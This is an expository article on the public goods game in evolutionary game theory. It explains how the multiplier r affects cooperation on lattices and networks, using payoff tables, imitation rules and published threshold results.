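# The public goods multiplier and cooperation on networks: when a moderate return promotes cooperation and a larger one erodes it

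## The public goods game and how it is played on a network

The public goods game is a model of a group whose members can each contribute to something that benefits them all. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool then grows by a fixed factor, the multiplier r, and all the players, including those who contributed nothing, split the result equally. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how behaviours spread when members of a population copy their more successful peers, simulate it with thousands of players. Much of their work concerns how r affects the number of contributors when players interact with their neighbours on a network.

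A laboratory version shows the difficulty. In an example from Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, an experimenter gives four people $10 each and promises to double whatever they put into the pool. If all four invest everything, each goes home with $20. But an invested dollar brings only 50 cents back to the person who invested it, so each of them does better by holding on to the money and taking a quarter of what the others' investments produce. If all four reason this way, nobody gains a cent. (Real people often contribute anyway.)

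### Payoffs in one group

Evolutionary models usually strip the choice down to all or nothing. A cooperator contributes 1 unit and a defector contributes 0. Write G for the group size and n for the number of cooperators in the group. The pool holds n units, the multiplier turns them into rn, and each of the G players receives an equal share:

- a defector earns rn/G
- a cooperator earns rn/G − 1

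Here n includes the player itself if it cooperates. Some works, including the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), describe the same game but count only the other cooperators, so they write the cooperator's payoff with n + 1 in place of n.

Consider a group of G = 5 players with multiplier r = 3, where each player can contribute 1 unit. If all five contribute, the pool of 5 becomes 15 and each player receives 3, which leaves 2 after subtracting the contribution. If one player withholds, the remaining 4 units become 12 and everyone receives 2.4. The defector keeps the full 2.4, while the four cooperators each earn 1.4. If nobody contributes, everybody earns 0. The table shows the choice from one player's point of view.

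| Cooperators among the other four | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Defecting earns 0.4 more than contributing in every row. A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back r/G = 0.6 of it, the own return, which economists call the marginal per capita return. The other four players also receive 0.6 each, so one contribution makes the group richer by r − 1 = 2 and the contributor poorer by 0.4. This conflict exists for every r between 1 and G. When r is below 1, contributing makes both the group and the contributor poorer.

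The literature has no standard name for r. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) lists "enhancement factor", "productivity factor" and "synergy factor", and "multiplication factor" is also common. Inconsistent symbols cause more confusion than the names. The review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) uses R for the multiplier and r for the "reduced" synergy factor R/G, which is the own return. When G = 5, a reduced synergy factor of 0.8 describes the same game as a multiplier of 4.

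### When r exceeds G

When r is larger than G, each unit a player contributes returns more than 1 to that player. With G = 5 and r = 6, each player earns 5 if all cooperate, while a lone defector among four cooperators earns 4.8. A player who cares only about its own payoff therefore does best by contributing, no matter what the others do, and there is no longer a dilemma. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* puts the turning point at r = G for a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random. If players imitate those who earn more, everybody ends up defecting below that value and cooperating above it.

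Within any single group, a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator at every r, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator has contributed. In the example with r = 6, the lone defector has 4.8 and each of its four partners has 3.8. The defector would earn 5 by contributing, so it would contribute if it weighed its own two options. But if players copy whoever is doing better, the cooperators would copy the defector and stop contributing.

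The result depends on whose payoffs the players compare, and over which games. Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-groups information exchange drives Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, simulated players who each belonged to several groups, and varied how much the income from other groups counted when two members of one group compared payoffs. When it counted for nothing, free riders took over whatever the multiplier r. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, also find that cooperators die out at any r, using a well-mixed calculation that places the two players who compare payoffs in each other's groups. The familiar threshold r = G assumes that the two incomes come from separately drawn groups.

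### Overlapping groups on a lattice

A network replaces random grouping with fixed neighbours. Each player occupies a node linked to the players it interacts with. The standard choice is the square lattice, a grid on which every player has four neighbours: above, below, left and right. Modellers join the opposite edges of the grid so that players at the edges also have four neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) acknowledges that real social networks look nothing like this, but defends lattices as a simple starting point that gives no strategy an initial advantage.

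On the square lattice, each player is at the centre of one group, made up of itself and its four neighbours, so G = 5. It also belongs to the four groups centred on its neighbours, so it plays five games at once. It makes the same choice in all of them, so a cooperator contributes 5 units in total. On other networks, a player with k neighbours plays k + 1 games.

Because the groups overlap, a player's influence extends beyond its neighbours. Thirteen different players fill the 25 seats in its five groups: the player itself (five times), its four neighbours (twice each), the four players diagonally next to it (twice each), and the four players two steps away in a straight line (once each). A diagonal player is not a neighbour, but its contributions add as much to the player's income as a neighbour's do.

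On a straight border between a large block of cooperators and a large block of defectors, again with r = 3, a cooperator belongs to groups that contain 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1 cooperators, 18 in all. It receives 18 × 3/5 = 10.8, contributes 5, and ends with 5.8. The defector facing it belongs to groups with 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0 cooperators, and those seven contributions bring it 4.2. The defector earns 1 more than the cooperator in each of the two groups they share, but the cooperator earns more overall because its three other groups consist mostly or entirely of cooperators. Researchers call this network reciprocity, and it allows cooperators on a lattice to survive at multipliers well below G.

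Models differ in which of these games they count. Szabó and Hauert note that a rigorous version would add up all five, but they count only the one the player hosts, because this speeds up the simulation and, they report, changes the dynamics little. Takiguchi and Nemoto also count one. Most other lattice studies sum all five, from Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues' *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) to *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026). Wang and Su's *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) takes the average instead. In the border example, counting one game gives the cooperator 1.4 and the defector 0.6, so the cooperator still leads, by 0.8 instead of the 1.6 under the full sum.

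On a lattice, averaging divides every payoff by five. It makes a larger difference on networks where some players have many more neighbours than others. If the model sums payoffs, a hub with 50 neighbours collects from 51 games and can earn far more than any of those neighbours. Averaging removes the advantage of playing more games. A model must also set how much cooperators contribute. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared cooperators who contribute 1 unit to every game with cooperators who split a single unit across all their games.

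### Copying a neighbour

Players in these models do not reason about what to do. They look at a neighbour and sometimes copy it. A typical simulation begins by making each player a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, and then repeats a small step many times:

1. The program picks a player x at random, and then one of x's neighbours, y.
2. It works out both payoffs, P(x) and P(y), from the games each of them plays.
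3. Player x takes over y's strategy with a probability W that depends on the difference between the two.

One round, or Monte Carlo step, consists of as many of these small steps as there are players, so that on average everyone gets one chance to change. Some authors reverse the third step, so that x tries to pass its strategy to y, which makes no difference on a lattice. Updating all players at once can change the results, and Perc and colleagues warn that it may produce spurious ones, especially when imitation involves little randomness.

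The usual formula for the probability is

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P(x) − P(y)) / K])

and the usual name for the rule is Fermi imitation, since the same function appears in statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. K sets the amount of noise. In the physics it would be the temperature; Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use its inverse as a measure of how strongly selection acts.

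When the two payoffs are equal, W is one half. If the neighbour earns 1 unit more, the player copies it almost always with K = 0.1, in about 88 per cent of cases with K = 0.5, and in about 55 per cent with K = 5. As K approaches zero, the player always copies a neighbour that earns more and never copies one that earns less. At any K above zero, it will sometimes copy a neighbour that earns less, which modellers interpret as a mistake or as poor information. On the border described above, with K = 0.5 and all five games counted, a defector that compares itself with the cooperator copies it 96 times in 100, while a cooperator that compares itself with the defector copies it 4 times in 100.

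Values of K from different papers can't always be compared directly. Helbing and colleagues sum payoffs and use K = 0.5. Perc and colleagues also divide the payoff difference by G, so the same amount of noise is K = 0.1 in their formula. Only the ratio of payoff to noise enters the formula, so a model that averages payoffs over five games at K = 0.5 behaves like one that sums them at K = 2.5.

The effect of the noise level K also depends on how groups overlap. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods*, compared two-player games with the group game on several regular networks. When players on the square lattice met only in pairs, the multiplier cooperators needed to survive was lowest at an intermediate K. In groups of five, cooperators did best as K approached zero, and the larger groups produced this pattern on every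 network in the study. Szolnoki and colleagues suggest that membership of the same group effectively links players who aren't neighbours, which blurs the differences between lattices.

Fermi imitation is the most common updating rule on lattices, but there are many others. For instance, Manfredi and colleagues let a player copy a neighbour who earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, and also make the player more likely to adopt the majority strategy in its neighbourhood.

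### The cooperation level

The cooperation level in a simulation is the long-run fraction of players who contribute. The program runs until this fraction stops drifting, then averages it over many further rounds. Players can only imitate strategies that are still in use, so a strategy that dies out by chance on a small grid never comes back, and a cooperation level of 0 or 1 may then be a fluke. Perc and colleagues recommend grids of 200 to 1,600 players a side and runs of ten thousand to a million rounds, with the larger figures for cases where a strategy is close to extinction.

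A run can end with only defectors, only cooperators, or a mix of both. Simulation studies often look for the critical multiplier, which on a lattice generally means the value of r above which some cooperators survive. Mathematical work tends to define it by the probability that cooperation takes over. Wang and Su assume that payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, in which case one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. They place one cooperator at random in a population of N players who otherwise all defect. By chance alone, its strategy would take over with probability 1/N, and selection favours cooperation if the actual probability is higher. The two critical multipliers need not be equal, even on the same network.

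In every model of the game, a larger r raises the return players get from their own contributions, and in most models the cooperation level rises with r. In some, however, it peaks at a moderate r and then falls. Liu, Jia and Rong (2019) found this in *Effects of enhancement level on evolutionary public goods game with payoff aspirations*, where players compare their income with a fixed level they consider good enough. The puzzle is which features of a model produce the peak.

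## The usual result: a higher multiplier brings more cooperation

The models in which cooperation rises steadily with r differ in how large r must be before any cooperators survive and how much further r must rise before they take over.

The simplest case is a well-mixed population. Suppose that a fraction x of the players cooperate. Any player can then expect (G − 1)x cooperators among its G − 1 partners, whatever its own strategy, so cooperators and defectors receive the same amount from the contributions of others. They differ only in the cooperator's own unit, which costs 1 and brings back r/G. If each strategy spreads at a rate proportional to its lead in payoff, the share of cooperators changes as

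dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/G − 1)

This is the replicator equation, the standard description of imitation in a large population. The direction of change depends only on the sign of r/G − 1, so the turning point is r = G whatever the starting share of cooperators. In groups of five, cooperators die out at a multiplier of 4.9 just as they do at 2, only more slowly.

### How neighbours help cooperators

Fixed neighbours remove this evenness. A player that has just copied a neighbour stands next to someone with the same strategy, so cooperators come to have more cooperators around them than defectors have. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, calculated the size of this effect for a population in which each player belongs to k groups of G members and payoffs influence copying only slightly. A cooperator then has, on average,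 one more cooperating partner than a defector has, not counting the group through which the two compete. On balance the cooperator loses 1 − r/G in each of its k groups, and the extra partner brings it r/G, so it comes out ahead when

r > Gk / (k + 1)

The formula holds for groups of two and of three. If every player belongs to two groups of three, selection favours cooperation when r exceeds 2, whereas in random groups r must exceed 3. If every player belongs to ten such groups, the threshold rises to 2.73, because one extra partner makes little difference when a player has so many.

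On a square lattice, the effect shows up as clusters of cooperators. The random starting arrangement favors defectors. In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) report that the number of cooperators typically falls until the survivors form compact groups, then recovers if r is high enough.

For groups of five, with payoffs summed over five games and K = 0.5, Helbing and colleagues report that cooperators survive when r is above 3.74 and eliminate the defectors when r is above 5.49. Between these values the two strategies coexist. At the lower threshold, a player gets back only about three quarters of each unit it contributes. The regular grid seems to matter little, because *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* reports a survival threshold of 3.75 for random networks in which everyone has four neighbours.

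Cooperators die out at r = 3, even though at that value a cooperator on a straight border earns more than the defector facing it. Straight borders favour cooperators, but a random starting population has mostly ragged ones. A single defector inside a block of cooperators earns more than each of its neighbours at any r below about 8.3.

The same weakness explains why defectors persist between r = 5 and r = 5.49, although a player there would earn more by contributing. At r = 5.2, a lone defector among cooperators earns 20.8 and would earn 21 by contributing, but its neighbours earn about 18.9 and tend to copy it. Once several defectors are next to each other, they reduce one another's income, and cooperators replace them. The lattice therefore helps both strategies survive, and spreads the sudden switch at r = G over a range of multipliers.

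### Group size, noise and uneven numbers of neighbours

On the square lattice, cooperators in larger groups can survive on a lower return from their own contribution, r/G. When Szolnoki and colleagues compared pairs with groups of five, cooperators survived at a lower r/G in the groups of five, although they needed a slightly higher r/G to take over completely. Szolnoki and Perc later tested groups of up to 445 players. In one set of runs, where a player could copy anyone in the group it hosted, defectors won at r/G = 0.74 in groups of five and at r/G = 0.24 in groups of 301. Each value was just below the survival threshold for its group size, by a similar margin. They correspond to multipliers of 3.7 and about 72, so cooperators in larger groups need a much larger r, but far less than the r = G they would need in a well-mixed population.

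Large groups also reverse the usual course of events. In groups of 301, cooperators first form strong clusters and drive the defectors close to extinction. The few remaining defectors then collect from so many contributors that they become the most successful players, and they can go on to eliminate the cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc think this late comeback stops cooperators from surviving at still lower multipliers.

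The advantage of large groups shrinks when players can copy more people. If a player could copy any member of any group it belonged to, defectors won at r/G = 0.6 even in groups of 445. If players also earned income only from the group they hosted, the survival threshold was lowest at an intermediate group size. Cooperators did best when players earned much of their income alongside people they could not copy.

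Noise also moves the thresholds. For pairs on the square lattice, cooperators do best at an intermediate noise level K. Szolnoki and colleagues found that with almost no noise or very strong noise, the threshold rises to r = G, so the lattice gives cooperators no help.

Uneven numbers of neighbours can have a far larger effect, depending on how much a cooperator contributes. Perc and colleagues review a 2008 study by Santos, Santos and Pacheco of scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many neighbours and most players have few. In one version a cooperator contributed a full unit to every game, and in the other it divided a single unit among all its games. With the divided unit, cooperation was viable once r reached 0.3 times the average group size (r = 1.5 for an average of four neighbours), less than half the value that lattices require. Cooperators took over completely at multipliers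 too low for any to survive on a regular network.

Dividing the unit helps hubs in particular. A hub with 50 neighbours contributes 1/51 to each of its games, so a defector earns only 1/51 more than the hub from a game they share, instead of 1 more. The hub still collects from all 51 games, and a cooperating hub with a high total income has many neighbours who may copy it. Uneven networks promote cooperation much less when cooperators contribute a full unit to every game. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) likens the full contributions to taxes that add up, and the divided unit to a limited resource spread over several causes.

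Cooperation also depends on which players are linked to each other. In work that Perc and colleagues summarise, cooperators on scale-free networks did worse when hubs linked mainly to other hubs, and better when hubs linked to players with few neighbours. Cooperators also did better on networks with many triangles, where a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other.

### A critical multiplier for any network

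A simulation covers one network at a time, while a formula for the threshold can cover many. Such a formula is easier to find if payoffs only slightly influence copying. The critical multiplier r* is then the value above which selection favours cooperation, meaning that a lone cooperator's strategy takes over more often than it would by chance. The usual formulas for regular networks also assume an infinite population, the same number of neighbours k for everybody, and no triangles, according to *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026).

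One such formula applies to death-birth updating, in which a random player gives up its strategy and its neighbours compete to replace it, with chances proportional to their fitness, a quantity that rises with payoff. It is

r* = (k + 1)² / (k + 3)

Han, Chen and Szolnoki (2024), in *When selection pays*, used the standard formula as the benchmark for a variant in which players join only the groups they form themselves, from some or all of their neighbours. With four neighbours, the formula gives a threshold multiplier of 3.57. In the variant, the threshold is 2.5 when each player forms a single group with all four neighbours. Taking part in the neighbours' groups makes cooperation harder here, because a cooperator's contributions to those groups also benefit the players it competes with.

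With eight neighbours, the standard formula gives a required multiplier of 7.36. As a share of group size, the required multiplier rises from 0.71 to 0.82, whereas in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations it fell as groups grew. Triangles may account for part of this difference. Wang and Su calculate r* = 5.79, or 0.64 of the group size, under the same updating rule on a square lattice that includes diagonal neighbours and so has many triangles.

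Wang and Su dropped the assumption that everyone has the same number of neighbours. Their theory, a preprint in 2024 and an article in *Science Advances* in 2026, gives r* for any connected network. It starts from a population in which payoffs have no influence at all and players copy neighbours at random. In this neutral process some links join a cooperator to a defector. If the cooperator earns more on average across such links, then even a slight influence of payoffs will tilt the outcome towards cooperation. For the rule in which a player compares itself with one neighbour, as in Fermi imitation, the condition is

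sum over all links of E[(xᵢ − xⱼ)(fᵢ − fⱼ)] > 0

where x is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, f is the player's average payoff over its games, and E is the average over the neutral process.

To evaluate the condition, one has to know how likely two given players are to have the same strategy. Wang and Su work this out by tracing strategies backwards. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on, so that a strategy's history is a random walk through the network. If the walks that start from players i and j meet, the two strategies have a common origin and must be the same. The expected time until they meet, τᵢⱼ, is zero when i and j are the same player, and otherwise satisfies

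τᵢⱼ = 1 + (1/2kᵢ) Σ τⱼₗ + (1/2kⱼ) Σ τᵢₗ

In the first sum l runs over the neighbours of i, and in the second over the neighbours of j. At each step, one of the two walkers moves to a random neighbour. A network of eight players has 28 pairs, which gives 28 linear equations. Their solution determines how often neighbours differ, and how much more a cooperator receives than the defector next to it for each unit of r. The threshold r* is the cost of contributing divided by this extra benefit.

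### Playing in one's own group

The star network shows where the benefit comes from. A star has one hub, and every other player, called a leaf, is connected only to the hub. Under death-birth updating a leaf always copies the hub and the hub always copies a leaf, so the leaves compete only with each other. Each leaf plays in two groups, the large group around the hub and the pair it hosts with the hub. All leaves receive the same share from the large group, so a cooperating leaf can gain an advantage only in its own pair, where the unit it contributes returns r/2 to it. It contributes 2 units in all, one per group, so it earns more than a defecting leaf when r/2 is above 2, which gives r* = 4 for a star of any size.

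Stars never favour cooperation when players help each other only in pairs and a helper gets nothing back from its own gift. The public goods game differs because part of the contribution returns to the contributor, which Wang and Su call self-reciprocity. Their results for other networks show how much the arrangement of groups matters. When many hubs all link to each other and each has many leaves, r* falls towards 2 if players compare themselves with one neighbour, and towards 4/3 under death-birth updating.

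On a fully connected network, a contributor's own return gives no competitive advantage. Every player hosts a group, but each group is the whole population, so a cooperator's contribution returns as much to every defector as to the cooperator. Defectors therefore earn exactly 1 more than cooperators at every r, as they do within any single group, and no finite multiplier closes the gap, even one greater than the number of players. The well-mixed threshold r = G does not apply because all players earn their incomes in the same groups.

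Wang and Su then computed r* for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. They did this for three updating rules: comparison with one neighbour, death-birth updating, and birth-death updating, in which a player with high fitness is more likely to pass its strategy on to a random neighbour.

| Updating rule | r* of 30 or less | r* above 30 | No finite r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one neighbour | 98.64% | 1.31% | 0.05% |
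| Death-birth | 99.12% | 0.83% | 0.05% |
| Birth-death | 99.06% | 0.89% | 0.05% |

The last column contains the six fully connected networks, one for each population size. The networks with the lowest r* have few links. They are lines under birth-death updating and star-like shapes under death-birth updating. In the equivalent game of gifts between pairs, no network of this size favours cooperation under birth-death updating or comparison with one neighbour, and more than half do not favour it under death-birth updating.

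Wang and Su present this as evidence that group games support cooperation on almost all networks. But a limit of 30 is generous, because no group in the survey has more than eight members, so above r = 8 every contribution more than repays the contributor. If the threshold is 20, imitation holds cooperation back at multipliers far above the point where the dilemma disappears. The same thing happens on a real network they analysed, the alliances among 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea. The tribes average 7.25 allies each, so the average group has 8.25 members, but r* lies between about 13 and 17, depending on the updating rule and on whether payoffs are averaged or summed.

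*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test to nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 players. The researchers used their own approximate theory, with death-birth updating, to check whether r* was below the average group size. Only 42 per cent passed. The share rose to 76 per cent when they strengthened the ties between players with few neighbours and weakened those between hubs.

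In both theories, strongly uneven numbers of neighbours make cooperation harder, the opposite of what Santos, Santos and Pacheco found. In Wang and Su's calculations, a little unevenness lowers r* slightly and more raises it. Their simulations of three networks with about four neighbours per player gave the same ranking, with cooperators doing best on a small-world network (a ring with some links moved at random), less well on a random network and worst on a scale-free one. The theories assume that payoffs influence players only weakly, that players contribute a full unit to every game and that incomes are averaged. In the 2008 simulations where unevenness strongly helped cooperation, players divided their contributions among their games and incomes were summed. The divided contribution probably explains much of the difference, since hubs helped much less without it.

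### The rise in recent simulations

Cooperation also rises with the multiplier in most models that add other features. In *Spatial public goods games with queueing and reputation*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made players on a square lattice wait in a queue before each game, and multiplied each contribution by both r and the time its contributor had spent in the queue. Cooperation rose with r at every speed of service. At four speeds, from slowest to fastest, cooperators began to survive at r = 1.7, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2, and the model's formula gives average waits of 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and 1 units of time. The product of r and the average wait at these thresholds is between 4.2 and 4.35 in all four cases, so the queue acts mainly as a second multiplier.

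Reputation separately lowered the four thresholds, to 1.1, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.6. In this case, players chose the neighbour with the best record of cooperation as their model 10% of the time, and a random neighbour otherwise.

Zhang, Yang and Zhu (2022), in *The evolution of cooperation in the public goods game*, also found that cooperation rose steadily with the multiplier, on scale-free networks of 500 players in four communities. It did so whether players compared themselves with a neighbour or with a standard based on all their neighbours' incomes. Cooperation was more common when fewer links joined the communities. *LMFPPO-UBP* likewise reports a gradual increase as r goes from 2 to 6 under Fermi imitation, and a smooth but lower curve when players learn from their own past rewards. When a more elaborate learning algorithm chose the strategies, cooperation became substantial only from r =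 5.1, close to the point where players get back as much from their own contribution as they put in.

Nearly all these models share three assumptions. First, players change strategy only in response to the difference between their own payoff and the payoffs of players they might copy or whose strategies might replace theirs, so raising everyone's payoff equally has no effect. The neighbourhood standard used by Zhang, Yang and Zhu is an exception, though it also changes with other players' payoffs. Second, everyone has to play, with no option of a small but safe income elsewhere. Third, r does not depend on how many members of a group contribute.

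## How the multiplier changes the payoffs of contributors and free riders

A larger multiplier r increases every player's share of the pool, including the shares of players who contribute nothing. Whether free riding therefore becomes more rewarding as r rises, eventually enough to make cooperation collapse, depends on how we measure the reward. There are three ways to measure it, and r affects each differently.

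### Three measures of the reward for free riding

The switching gain is how much a player's payoff changes if it defects instead of contributing and the rest of its group acts as before. The player saves 1 unit but loses the r/G it would have got back from its own contribution, so it gains 1 − r/G. This gain shrinks as r grows and is negative when r is above G.

The within-group gap, a defector's payoff minus that of a cooperator in the same group, is 1 at every r.

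The free-riding return is the defector's whole payoff, rn/G when n players contribute. If n stays the same, it rises in proportion to r.

For a group of five, the numbers are:

| Multiplier r | Switching gain | Within-group gap | Payoff of a lone defector | Payoff of each player if all five contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 3 |
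| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 1 | 4.8 | 5 |

A lone defector earns three times as much at r = 6 as at r = 2, while the payoff from full cooperation grows fivefold, so defecting from a cooperative group becomes less worthwhile as r rises. The gap of 1 between the defector and its partners also shrinks relative to what the players earn. At r = 2 the defector earns almost three times as much as its partners, but at r = 6 it earns only about a quarter more.

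The switching gain and the gap differ because a defection also lowers the other players' payoffs. If one member of a fully cooperating group of five stops contributing at r = 3, it gains 0.4 and each partner loses 0.6, which makes the gap 1. At r = 6, the defector loses 0.2 and each partner loses 1.2, so the gap is still 1. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, describe defection as an act of spite once contributing returns more to a player than it puts in, since the defector accepts a lower payoff and hurts everyone else more. Hauert's online tutorial *Public goods games* (2005) calls the case of r above the group size by-product mutualism, because selfish players then choose to contribute and their partners benefit incidentally.

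Published papers sometimes mix up these quantities. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* states that a defector always earns more than a cooperator as long as r is below G. Within a single group this condition is unnecessary, because the defector earns more at any r, but the switching gain does change sign at r = G. Hauert and McAvoy use "marginal per capita return" for r itself, whereas economists use it for r/G. In the introduction to their paper, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues reverse the well-mixed result, stating that cooperation wins when r is below the group size, although their own equations give the opposite.

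### Comparing players from different groups

An imitator often compares itself with someone in different groups, and the cooperator can then earn more. With r = 3, for example, one group of five might contain four cooperators and one defector, and another might contain one cooperator and four defectors. In each group, the defectors earn 1 more than the cooperators. Across both groups, though, the five cooperators average 1.04 and the five defectors 0.96, because most of the cooperators are in the more cooperative group and most of the defectors are in the other. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

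The general rule is short. Let n_C be the average number of cooperators in a cooperator's group, including itself, and n_D the average number in a defector's group. The cooperator's lead is then

(r/G)(n_C − n_D) − 1

In the example, n_C is 3.4 and n_D is 1.6, so the lead is 0.6 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.08. For two players in the same group, n_C equals n_D, so the lead is −1 for any r. In random groups from a very large population, n_C exceeds n_D by 1 because the cooperator counts itself, so the lead is r/G − 1, as in the replicator equation. This is the switching gain with its sign reversed. Imitators in such a population therefore end up where players who weigh their own options would, so r = G is the turning point for both.

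In a smaller population the two no longer match exactly. A cooperator cannot be its own partner, so it has slightly fewer cooperators to meet than a defector has, and n_C − n_D falls from 1 to (N − G)/(N − 1) in a population of N players. The cooperator leads when

r > G(N − 1)/(N − G)

*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold that a constant multiplier r must exceed for selection to favour cooperation when payoffs influence imitation only slightly. For groups of five, the threshold is 5.21 with 100 players and 9 with ten. It grows without limit as the population size N falls towards the group size G. The two are equal on a fully connected network, where every group includes the whole population.

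Cooperation still rises steadily with r in this model. With 100 players, groups of five and the weak selection that Wang and colleagues used in their simulations, their formula gives a long-run share of cooperators of 39.5 per cent for r = 3 and 58.5 per cent for r = 7.

### Neighbours on the square lattice

Let S be the number of cooperators that a player on the square lattice meets over its five groups. The count includes the player itself, if it cooperates, and counts anyone who shares several groups with it once for each of them. A cooperator earns rS_C/5 − 5 and a defector rS_D/5, so the cooperator's lead over a neighbouring defector is

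r(S_C − S_D)/5 − 5

If the cooperator meets more cooperators than the defector does, a larger r raises its payoff relative to the defector's, and it earns more than the defector once r exceeds 25/(S_C − S_D). If the defector meets more, the cooperator earns less at every r, and the gap widens as r increases. Averaging the five payoffs instead of adding them does not change the threshold.

Take first the straight boundary described earlier, between a cooperating half and a defecting half, where S is 18 for the cooperator and 7 for the defector facing it. The lead is 11r/5 − 5, so the cooperator is ahead once r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27. (If players count only the game they host, the cooperator has 4 and the defector 1, and the threshold falls to 5/3.)

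A lone cooperator on the defecting side, two steps from the boundary, has a single defector between it and the cooperating half. Across its five groups, the lone cooperator counts itself five times and the boundary cooperator two steps away once, so S = 6. The defector between them touches both the cooperating half and the lone cooperator, and has S = 9. The lone cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is −3r/5 − 5, which is negative at every r and falls as r grows. At r = 3 the lone cooperator loses 1.4 while the defector earns 5.4. At r = 5 it earns 1 and the defector earns 9.

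The defector in the middle has another cooperating neighbour, the one at the boundary, which now has S = 19. The table gives the cooperator's lead in each comparison.

| Multiplier r | Cooperator at a plain straight boundary | Lone cooperator, against the defector in the middle | Boundary cooperator, against the same defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | −6.2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −6.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | −7.4 | 3 |
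| 5 | 6.0 | −8.0 | 5 |

A larger r thus widens the defector's payoff lead over the lone cooperator but weakens its position against the boundary cooperator. The second effect matters much more under Fermi imitation with K = 0.5. Even at r = 2, the defector copies the lone cooperator less than once in 100,000 comparisons, so a wider lead hardly changes how often this happens. Its chance of copying the boundary cooperator rises from 12 per cent at r = 2 to 88 per cent at r = 3.

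In such a comparison, the difference S_C − S_D depends on the cooperator's own unit and the choices of 12 other players. The cooperator's unit counts five times in its total and twice in the defector's, a net advantage of 3. Six players share more groups with the cooperator and add 8 to the difference if all of them cooperate. Another six share more groups with the defector and subtract 8 if they all cooperate. Four others share equally many groups with both, so their contributions cancel out. The difference therefore always lies between −5 and 11.

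The straight boundary reaches the maximum of 11, so below r = 2.27 no cooperator on the lattice can earn more than a defector next to it. On a randomly filled lattice, the players on the two sides balance on average and only the 3 remains, so the average cooperator earns less than the defector next to it unless r exceeds 25/3, about 8.33. This threshold is higher than the r = 5 of a well-mixed population because a cooperator and its neighbour share two groups, and the neighbour benefits from what the cooperator contributes there. This is why cooperators decline at first in simulations that start from a random mix.

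Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, removed the noise from imitation, so that a player copied a randomly chosen neighbour whenever that neighbour earned more. They started 90,000 players from a random mix and ran the game for 2,000 rounds at each r. The cooperation level stayed flat over wide ranges of r and jumped up at about 3.57, 4.17 and 5, which are the thresholds 25/7, 25/6 and 25/5 for differences in S of 7, 6 and 5. At the first jump, a cooperator with S = 16 starts to earn more than a defector with S = 9. Alfaro and Sanjuán calculate a last step at 25/3, where isolated defectors start to earn less than the cooperators around them, but so few defectors remain that the step is barely visible.

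Every jump was upward, and the formula suggests why. A cooperator can lead a defector only if S_C is larger than S_D, and in that case a higher r increases its lead. So if the arrangement of players stays fixed, raising r may put a cooperator ahead but never costs it a lead it already has. This is true on any network, because the cooperator's lead is r times a difference in how much cooperation the two players have in their groups, minus a cost that does not depend on r. In Wang and Su's example of an uneven network, the cooperator they single out overtakes its neighbour at r = 360/89, or about 4.04.

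### Does a large multiplier weaken incentives?

The claim that too large a multiplier erodes cooperation is often easier to accept as a whole than in parts. Written out, the simplest argument for it has four steps:

1. Raising r raises the income of free riders.
2. A higher income from free riding makes contributing less attractive by comparison.
3. Players change strategy in response to that comparison.
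4. Therefore, beyond some value of r, fewer players contribute.

If the number of contributors stays the same, free riders earn more when r rises, but so do contributors. Players in most models respond to payoff comparisons, so the effect on the appeal of contributing depends on which payoffs they compare. If a player weighs its own two options in a group of five, its net loss from contributing one unit falls from 0.6 at r = 2 to 0.2 at r = 4. If it compares itself with others in the same group, the payoff gap between contributors and free riders stays the same. If it compares itself with neighbours from other groups, the effect depends on which of them meets more cooperators. It is therefore wrong to say that a high multiplier "weakens incentives" in the standard game. Wang and colleagues treat r as the inverse of the strength of the dilemma, so cooperation evolves more easily when r is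 larger.

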